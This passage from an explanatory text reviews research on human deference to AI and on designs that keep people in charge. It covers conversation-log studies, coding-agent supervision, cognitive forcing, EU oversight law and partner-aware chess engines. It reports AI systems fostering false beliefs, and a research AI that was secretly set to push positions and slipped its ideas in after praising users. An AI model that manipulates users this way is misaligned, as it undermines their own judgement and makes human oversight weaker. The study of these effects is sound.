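Detection rates and tournament games cover only a few professions. To find out how much people defer to AI in ordinary use, researchers can analyse people's conversations with it or ask people about their habits. Chatbot companies hold millions of conversations, so these samples are far larger than any experiment's. But researchers neither assigned the people in them to use AI nor tested them afterwards.

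### Who leads an ordinary conversation

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, over two weeks of April and May 2026. The researchers did not see the conversations. Anthropic ran their questions through Clio, a tool that uses a language model to label each conversation, and gave them only grouped results.

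The researchers used the Human Agency Scale, which some of them had developed for an earlier survey of workers, to measure how much control people kept.

| Level | Who does the work | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone | 18% together with H2 |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input | (see H1) |
| H3 | The person and the AI are equal partners | 10% together with H5 |
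| H4 | The person leads and the AI assists | 72% |
| H5 | The AI needs the person's continuous involvement | (see H3) |

The researchers illustrate the levels with conversations from a public collection. In one, a user asks in a single sentence for a story about a battle between two rival pilots, and the AI invents the plot, so it handles the task alone. In another, the AI guesses which synthesiser is on an old record, and the user replies that it sounds more like a different model. The user and the AI count as equal partners here because the AI contributes knowledge of instruments and the user has listened closely to the record.

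The AI worked alone or nearly so in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides and 53% of those about converting documents, but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. The labelling instructions define H4 as a case where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", and someone with a rash has to describe it and answer questions about it. The conversation can therefore count as led by the person even if they accept the AI's diagnosis without question, so the low medical figure doesn't necessarily mean that people keep most control where their health is at risk.

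By this definition, Brian would lead his own turns in Pandemic because Dana can't plan them until he tells her which cards he holds, even though she chooses all four actions. The 72% figure is good evidence that people rarely hand over a whole task in one request, but much weaker evidence that they judge what they get back.

### What people do with the answer

Shao and colleagues also had the model label how people used the AI's answers, which comes closer to measuring deference. They compared these labels with the task's stakes, which the model rated by how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm a mistake could do. Private notes count as ephemeral, a review of a colleague's code as operational, a carefully worded email to a client as consequential, and a regulatory filing as high-stakes. About a third of conversations had no task to rate. Of the rest, 44% were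 consequential and 12% high-stakes.

People used the answer unchanged in 21% of ephemeral conversations and 13% of high-stakes ones. The true figures may be lower, since people can edit the text after they leave the chat. Conversations also grew longer as the stakes rose, from an average of 6.5 turns to 12.4. This suggests that people generally take more care when more depends on the result.

People mainly reworked the AI's answer in 46% of conversations about ephemeral tasks and 60% of those about consequential tasks, but in 52% of those about high-stakes tasks, the top category. More people asked for explanations instead in high-stakes tasks (21%, compared with 11% for consequential tasks). Shao and colleagues warn that human oversight may weaken on the tasks where it matters most.

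A different mix of tasks could also produce this drop. Legal and financial guidance has the largest share of high-stakes conversations, about 24%, and someone who asks what a contract clause means has no draft to rework. A request for an explanation may be the start of a careful check or the last thing a person does before accepting the answer, and both get the same label. Even so, people took the answer as it was in 13% of the high-stakes conversations, or about 2,500 cases.

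People did often object. About half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 79% of these the person tried to resolve it. When people challenged the model's reasoning, the friction led to something useful 82% of the time. But a mistake that nobody notices may cause no friction, so these figures don't measure how many errors people miss.

All of these results depend on a language model's labels. For each question, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations. The model's accuracy was 56% at first, so they rewrote the instructions until it got all ten right. This is a weak test because they used the same ten conversations to revise the instructions and to test the model. They could not check the labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

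Anthropic also supplied the data, but the researchers reached their conclusions independently. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. The sample excludes products such as Claude Code, where the AI carries out long series of actions by itself. These products account for a large and growing share of AI use at work, so the 18% probably understates how often AI now works with little human input.

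### When people hand over personal judgements

A person can defer to an AI without being harmed. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to identify conversations where harm was likely. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

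They describe someone who wants to protect a forest and asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect that person's position, the action no longer expresses their values, even though they could still have written a comment that did. Deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment, and neither does every loss of skill. People who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation are not disempowered in this sense. Nor is Brian when he lets Dana plan his turns, if what he values is winning. The definition therefore leaves out some losses of agency that could matter to him.

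A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds of conversation: those that could give people false beliefs, those in which people handed moral judgements to the AI, and those in which people handed over decisions or actions that depend on their values. A model rated each kind from none to severe. For example, handing over a few significant decisions counted as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counted as severe.

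Sharma and colleagues applied these ratings to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. The other two problems were each severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day.

Rates this low are hard to measure. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but wrongly rating one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, which would make the rates too low. The comparison between topics is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. When moderate cases are included, the potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations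 about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so it lowers the overall average.

When users handed over an action to the AI, it most often wrote a complete script for something personal, which they appeared to follow. Some users asked what to reply to a romantic partner, sent the AI's text and came back for the next message. Others later told the AI that they regretted a message because it hadn't sounded like them. In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that people had acted against their values, and in 0.048% they found signs that people had adopted false beliefs. They consider these figures minimums, because people who regret following an AI may never tell it.

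The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. The researchers could not determine the cause. The mix of rated conversations may have changed even if people's behaviour did not, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

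People gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. Their ratings were lower than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but higher when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs. Ratings can therefore reveal deference that people regret, but not deference that has misled them without their noticing. Good ratings may also reflect a real wish to hand over a decision, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A company that trained its models only to get good ratings could not tell whether people had wanted to hand over a decision or had been misled.

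### How people supervise a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files, writes code and runs commands to reach a goal that the user sets. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions that 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per instruction.

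Approvals follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people accepted 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. It also announces that an automated check will replace manual approval by default for most subscribers.

This division of work is reasonable if the important decisions are in the plan. But counting decisions weights them equally, and one detail of execution can matter more than several planning decisions. For example, a shop owner may choose every page of a new website while the agent chooses how to store customers' passwords. Similarly, if Brian decides to cure the black disease and Dana works out how, Brian has made the planning decision without playing his own turn.

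Users with more expertise handed over more work and succeeded more often. Each instruction led to about 12 actions in experts' sessions and 5 in novices' sessions. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model rated it successful and there was firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests. By this measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

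Someone who knows the subject can therefore delegate a lot without losing control, because they can specify what they want and recognise when they haven't got it. But the model rated expertise from the same transcript, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a user may look more expert just because the session went smoothly. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar value, but this does not remove the problem.

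People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users in an earlier Anthropic study let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, the figure was over 40% among people who had used it for at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

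These two changes are consistent, because a person who approves every action can stop the agent at each request, while a person who lets it run has to interrupt it. Experienced users may have moved from checking each step to watching for problems. This could be better or worse supervision, depending on how many problems they catch. Users may also have learned to change the settings, since Claude Code at the time asked before every action by default. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, includes this explanation. People who never came to trust the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

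### What workers say about effort and control

Conversation records don't show how hard a person thought before replying to an AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) instead surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, and collected more than 900 examples of how they had used generative AI at work. For each example, the workers described any critical thinking they had done and rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

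Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. The workers also reported spending less effort on finding information and solving problems, and more on checking the AI's answers and fitting them to their needs.

This matches the experiment in which recruiters with a better AI put less effort into each résumé, but the survey cannot show that confidence in the AI made people think less. Workers may trust the AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. The researchers also didn't measure whether the AI's answers were right, so they could not tell overreliance from a sensible decision to save effort. People can also misjudge their own effort, and someone who skims a fluent answer and finds nothing wrong may honestly report having evaluated it.

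In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, which introduced the Human Agency Scale, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much control they wanted over tasks from their own jobs. Workers welcomed automation for about 46% of the tasks, often because it would free time for more valuable work. Equal partnership was the most commonly preferred level on the scale in 47 of the occupations. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered technically necessary.

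The gap between workers and experts could mean that workers value taking part for its own sake. They might also doubt that the AI is good enough or fear for their jobs. Such preferences may not last once people try giving up control, since participants in the Lego experiment preferred to let the robot assign their work. The survey can't be compared directly with the finding that people led 72% of conversations, because it covered whole tasks and future agents, while most of those conversations were short exchanges with a chatbot.

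### Clinicians who worry more about others

The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,700 physicians in January and February 2026 and found that 88% had some concern about skill loss from AI (*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 2026). According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026), 70% worried about current medical students and residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. Only 28% worried about themselves, though this rose to 35% among doctors early in their careers.

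Physicians may be right to think they are at less risk of deskilling, since half of those in the survey had practised for at least 20 years, and most of the deskilling in trials has been people failing to learn new skills. But people can also lose a skill without noticing, as the Polish doctors may have done.

A smaller survey also found general worry alongside personal confidence. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 US doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). Deskilling concerned 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses. Yet 73% of these clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source.

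The survey did not test whether clinicians could catch AI errors. Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI product for clinical decisions, Healthcare Dive notes, but its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, thinks more clinicians may miss errors than the survey suggests. In the survey, 77% of clinicians said they verify AI answers, many by following citations and links to sources. Those checks would not reveal, for example, that an AI had cited a real and accurate study but left out others that point to a different treatment.

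The percentages also don't show how common deskilling is. The Association of American Medical Colleges notes that there is little empirical evidence so far of widespread deskilling among professionals. That 88% of physicians worry about it is a good reason to study it, but doesn't show that they are right.

### How a person can lead and still defer

Conversation records show that people ask questions, rewrite drafts and raise objections, but they seldom show whether the AI's advice was right or what happened next. Surveys can cover what happens outside the chat, but they measure what people believe about their own skills, and those beliefs can be unreliable. In experiments, people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers while feeling more confident than people who had no AI.

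Neither kind of evidence rules out that people lead most of the time and defer when it matters. This can happen within a single conversation. Suppose a tenant uses an AI to write a letter ending her lease. Over twelve turns, she gives the dates, asks for a friendlier tone, deletes a paragraph and rewrites the ending. The AI states that she must give one month's notice. Her lease requires two, but she doesn't check, and the mistake costs her a month's rent. A model labelling this conversation could reasonably record that she led it and reworked the AI's text, even though she deferred to the AI on the notice period.

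The problem can also arise across many conversations. Someone might lead 95 of 100 conversations, mostly about emails and recipes, and follow the AI without question in the other 5, which concern an illness and a mortgage. If each of those 5 matters 40 times as much to this person as each of the others, the AI has decided about two thirds of what was at stake, even though a count of conversations would put the person's share of control at 95%.

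People may defer to AI more on important questions because they know less about them. They know what tone they want in an email, so they can direct the AI and reject what they dislike. But they ask about a diagnosis or a contract because they lack the knowledge to settle the question themselves, so they may also be unable to judge the answer. This explanation fits the high rates that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations about health and relationships, and the drop in reworking that Shao and colleagues found at the highest stakes.

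Other results count against it, since people used answers unchanged least often when the stakes were highest. Both studies labelled conversations one at a time and did not follow individuals across conversations. If people lead 72% of conversations overall, everyone may lead about that often, or most people may nearly always lead while a minority hardly ever do. In the second case, the overall figure would not show that the minority was at much greater risk.

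To find out, researchers would need volunteers who shared all their conversations for several months. Before asking the AI about an important decision, the volunteers would write down what they would do without it, and afterwards they would report what they did. Experts could then check the advice, and the researchers could compare how often each person adopted bad advice on something that mattered to them with how often that person seemed to be in charge.

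## Changing the procedure so that the person decides

When people write down an answer before consulting an AI, researchers can measure how much they defer to it, and the step may also make them defer less. Someone who has already committed to a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Designers can add this step to a procedure without changing the AI. They can also change the form of the AI's help, or keep the AI out of a discussion until someone asks for it.

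### Making people think before they see the answer

Doctors already use cognitive forcing without AI, through checklists and pauses for reflection that interrupt a first impression before it becomes a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions for AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

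In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
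| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost on questions the AI got wrong. But they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, and their total score hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% with forcing. People in the forcing condition probably rejected a few more good suggestions along with the bad ones.

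People's own judgement counted for more, as the gap between how often they followed correct and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 percentage points to 19. But if people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would lower total accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time, because there would be fewer wrong suggestions to catch and more correct ones to reject. This estimate is rough, since the small drop in how often people followed correct suggestions could be due to chance.

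Forcing also made the system seem more complex. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff who could choose a design would tend to pick one that led them to catch fewer errors. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so it is still unclear whether answering first works better than waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by how much they enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both rates fell by about a quarter, so this is only weak evidence that the benefit was uneven. The difference between the groups was larger when people also had to choose the best replacement. With forcing, correct answers to questions the AI got wrong rose from 2% to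 11% in the first group, but only from 3% to 6% in the second.

### When answering first leads to more reliance

People who try a problem alone may discover that they need help. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles with tempting wrong answers: the bat-and-ball question and the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors. People without AI got 33% right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49% right, and those who had a chance to answer alone before consulting it got 67%.

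The last group got only 38% right on their first attempt. They then asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the people who had it from the start. Its answers were always right, so asking more helped, but it could have done harm if the answers had been wrong. The step that was supposed to make people think for themselves may therefore have worked by making them use the AI more. This group also had two attempts at each puzzle while the others had one, so the second attempt may explain some of the gain.

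*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern among doctors. An AI called PULSE improved diagnoses about equally whether doctors saw its evidence from the start or after making their own diagnosis, but those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI more in the end. This helps patients when the AI is right, but a designer would expect a step meant to protect independent judgement to have the opposite effect.

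Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, also compared the two orders in a randomised trial with clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether its opinion came first or second, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

Having the person answer first also doesn't keep the two judgements independent if the person then tells the AI their answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight models, mostly on published medical cases, and found that a clinician's diagnosis can change the AI's later advice for better or worse. An AI that adopts a doctor's mistake gives the doctor false confirmation. To prevent this, a hospital could have the AI record its own answer before it sees the doctor's.

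### How much time people have

The value of thinking first depends on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine that they were city council members deciding whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water, and to explain their reasoning in an essay. Everyone had seven documents of varying reliability, and most participants also had a GPT-4o chatbot for some or all of the time. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements of how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for errors.

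| When the chatbot was available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who got the chatbot late did worst, and many ran out of time before they could use it effectively. When people had 30 minutes, the order reversed, but the differences between the groups were too small to rule out chance.

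Late access led to more balanced essays than having no AI, but not to higher scores. On average, people who never had the chatbot gave 4.4 more arguments for one side than for the other, compared with 3.4 for people with late access. Some people with late access wrote their own case first and then asked the chatbot for the other side. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered the main points of 2.0 documents on average, compared with 3.0 for those who never had it.

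So it makes sense to have people think first when a decision can wait, but not necessarily in an emergency department. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites evidence that giving advice before the first decision may better balance speed and accuracy under time pressure.

### Questions about an AI's plan

An AI makes many decisions while drafting a report, and a person can't make each one first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested asking people about the AI's plan instead. In the study, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to work out what would happen if the most important step failed or changed,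 and a third did both. The control group only clicked "Proceed".

Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who imagined a changed step accepted the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either question is better than none. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Users' opinions were again a poor guide, since they found the question about a changed step more helpful than the one about assumptions.

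Forcing has also failed where mistakes are serious. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy mental effort less.

### Help without a verdict

A person can complete a forcing step and still adopt the AI's answer a moment later, and adding an explanation often doesn't prevent this. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Some designers therefore leave out the AI's answer.

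Tim Miller proposed a procedure called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The AI sets out evidence for and against each possible answer, without necessarily recommending one. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask for the evidence for and against it, then do the same for a blood clot. The doctor chooses which possibilities to examine and how to weigh them. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making very large numbers of decisions.

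*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that measures the weight of each piece of evidence. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. If 60% of people with an illness have a certain symptom and 20% of people without it do, the ratio is 3. Its logarithm is positive, so the symptom supports the diagnosis. If the two percentages were swapped, the logarithm would be negative and the symptom would count against the diagnosis.

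People made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with recommendations, and relied on the AI less. They were also slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right. The overall gain in accuracy outweighed these mistakes, but they would matter more with an AI that is nearly always right.

The person also has to do more work. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation, and the extra effort is most worthwhile when they are accountable for the result and have time to explore. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found this preference among physicians treating simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some saw one recommended treatment, and others saw options to consider or options to avoid. Twenty-three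 participants commented that they would rather see what to do than what not to do. Six described confusion or discomfort when the AI suggested several options.

The sepsis study suggests that physicians may have had more attention for the patient when they were given a single recommendation. This is a serious objection to evaluative AI, because people who spend effort interpreting a display have less left for the decision. But the physicians' comments were about what they found difficult, so they don't show which display led to the best treatment.

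An AI can also ask questions, much as the guided tutor in the Turkish school gave hints. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically sound. Some read an AI's explanation of what was wrong with an argument, and others got the same information as a question. For example, an AI can ask whether one case proves a general claim instead of stating that it doesn't. People who got questions recognised flawed arguments better than those who got explanations or no help.

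The AI in that experiment was always right, so its questions pointed people to real flaws. A question also directs attention, and someone who reaches their own conclusion by answering it may not notice that the AI chose what they thought about. Asking people questions gives them more to do, but it may give them less influence than it seems to.

Leaving out the AI's recommendation may be most useful for preserving skill. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments on decisions about nutrition. People made better decisions when they saw a recommendation with an explanation, but did not learn from it. The same happened when they answered first and saw the AI's recommendation afterwards. They both decided better and learned only when they got an explanation without a recommendation, and so had to work out the answer from it.

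Answering first can therefore improve a decision without teaching the person anything. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds to the evidence that changing the order isn't enough. The researchers randomly assigned 552 US adults to practise checking health claims with an AI that gave its answer first, an AI that gave the evidence first, or sources only. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims with evidence but no AI answer. The odds of a correct judgement were 0.79 times as high in the evidence-first group as in the answer-first group (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The interval rules out a meaningful advantage for evidence first, at least in that form. The AI gave its verdict in both AI groups, which may be why this result differs from Gajos and Mamykina's third experiment.

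### Controlling when an AI may speak

In a group, designers can also control how easily the AI joins the conversation. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of people who knew each other hold three discussions by video call with a talking AI called Lisa. They planned pizzas for a school celebration, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. The researchers secretly gave Lisa a position to argue for in each discussion. Every pair used three arrangements:

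- At the table, Lisa appeared beside the two people and could speak whenever the conversation paused.
- At the edge, Lisa appeared smaller and could raise a hand, but could speak only after someone invited it in. Either person could send it out again.
- In private rooms, each person could consult Lisa alone, and it was absent from the shared conversation.

Participants had more control over Lisa than they used. When Lisa was at the edge, most participants noticed its raised hand and invited it in earlier than they had intended, often out of curiosity. Most pairs then kept it at the table for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly frustrated them. Sending Lisa out took one click, but it could mean negotiating with the other person, and some participants gave in to avoid friction.

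The private rooms gave pairs time to talk without Lisa, the AI, and most agreed on a plan before consulting it. They also decided what to bring back. But people often didn't notice Lisa's influence, because it praised a person's idea and then attached its own. In one pair, both people had agreed on cultural experiences but returned from their rooms talking about trade. Some people asked Lisa for arguments to use against each other. When both people heard Lisa, they could challenge it together, though many were more polite to it than they would have been alone.

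Participants' ratings of how much Lisa had influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between the arrangements. The private conversations suggest that people may not have noticed Lisa's influence, so the ratings don't establish that it was equal. The researchers could have measured the influence by varying Lisa's position within a discussion topic, but they did not. The arrangements also differed in both how visible Lisa was and how much control people had, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

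These procedures share some weaknesses with the board-game remedies. Delaying an AI's advice can allow a preventable mistake, as the limits on talk do in The Crew. Most pairs soon stopped using their control over Lisa, as groups ignore the vaguer limits in Shadows over Camelot. A rule that the person must answer first is harder to ignore, although someone in a hurry can enter an arbitrary answer.

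Hiding information, as Hanabi does, is mostly not an option, because an AI that helps with a diagnosis needs the test results. Withholding them would give the doctor a larger role by making the AI worse. Designers can hide the doctor's provisional diagnosis from the AI, and the AI's from the doctor, until both have answered, since neither needs the other's answer to form their own. But once they compare answers, the doctor can still defer to the AI every time.

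### Rules that require a human decision

An organisation can avoid all these designs by having an employee click "approve", unless the law requires more. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

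In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

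A company therefore cannot escape the rule just because somebody else signs the refusal. But a lender who nearly always agrees with the score may still be catching its errors, as Brian did in the invented example about following advice. A court would need to know what the lender does when a score is wrong.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August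 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each person would confirm 80% of false matches. Requiring both to confirm would lower that to 64% if their errors were independent, but leave it at 80% if the same resemblances fooled both.

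Ben Green argues that such requirements can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the employee who approved the result. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency adopts it.

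The experiments on cognitive forcing support Green's demand for evidence, because a plausible procedure can work for decisions about meals and fail for decisions about psychiatric patients. They do not support dropping human review. A reviewer who misses most errors may still catch some, and people affected by a decision can appeal to a reviewer who has the authority to reverse it. Green's objection is strongest when an agency would not have dared to use the algorithm without a reviewer and the reviewer changes almost nothing.

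A rule can also require people to show that they understand what they have approved. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027. The program committee reasons in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

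This rule doesn't establish who found the proof, and an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. The rule also takes time from authors and anyone who watches the videos. But explaining a proof is harder than signing it. If Jane had to explain why her pawn should go to Algiers before she could agree to the move, Dana might still choose it, but Jane would have to look at the board.

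## Changing the AI so that it leaves room for the person

Dana could also give her teammates more to do by planning differently. If she has to go home early, she could leave the team in a position that Brian and Jane know how to finish, instead of halfway through a plan that only she understands. Developers can try to build AI systems that similarly make plans their users can understand and finish. They can also train an AI to keep people's options open, or write rules about when it should leave a decision to the user.

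### Chess engines that allow for a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess engines built for teams in which a strong and a weak player control the same pieces. The researchers wanted an engine whose weak partner could take over at any point and still play well. The strongest move can then be a poor choice, because it may lead to a position with only one good continuation, which the weak player won't find.

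The researchers used two kinds of team chess. In one, a coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners may not consult. In the other, called hand-and-brain chess, the strong partner is the brain and names a type of piece, and the weak partner is the hand and chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often skips the best move in favor of one that suits a weaker hand.

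The standard of comparison was Leela, an open-source engine that plays far better than any person. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players. The version in most of the experiments imitates people who play better than only about a fifth of the users of Lichess, an online chess site. Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of engine to work with it:

- The tree engine searches ahead using only Maia's predictions, so it plans around the moves a weak player is likely to make.
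- The expector engine looks two moves ahead, one by each side, and considers every way the coin could fall. It then picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand-and-brain chess, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
- The attuned engine is a copy of Leela with further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each engine then joined Maia against a team of Leela and another Maia. With a draw counted as half a win, all three engines scored more than 50% in both kinds of chess. The best results were 66% for the expector engine in the coin-flip game and 60% for the tree engine in hand-and-brain chess. Yet Leela beat them easily at ordinary chess, where the expector engine scored 14% and the tree engine less than 1%. A team of two Maias lost to Leela's team, so being weaker was not an advantage in itself.

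To explain the expector engine's success, the researchers measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. The engine's own moves lowered it by 1.37 percentage points on average, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But Maia's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points with the expector engine as its partner, compared with 4.21 with Leela.

Part of that difference came from making the other team play worse. The expector engine often left the opposing Maia in positions where it was likely to blunder. In hand-and-brain chess, the tree engine's choices made its partner's moves slightly worse than the ones Maia would have made alone, but also caused problems for the opponents. A doctor who works with an AI has no opponent, so some of the advantage would not carry over.

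All the weak partners were programs, and the engines were designed to win, not to give their partners influence. These goals can conflict. An engine can protect a weak partner by steering towards positions where almost any move is good enough, which improves the partner's play but makes its choices matter less.

An engine also has to account for how its partner plays, not only how well. The researchers tested the expector engine with 23 programs that each imitated a particular Lichess player, although the engine relied on a general model of players at that level. It scored a median of 53% and was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. But engines designed for Maia lost when their partner was a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but played in a very different style.

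### People who could choose their role

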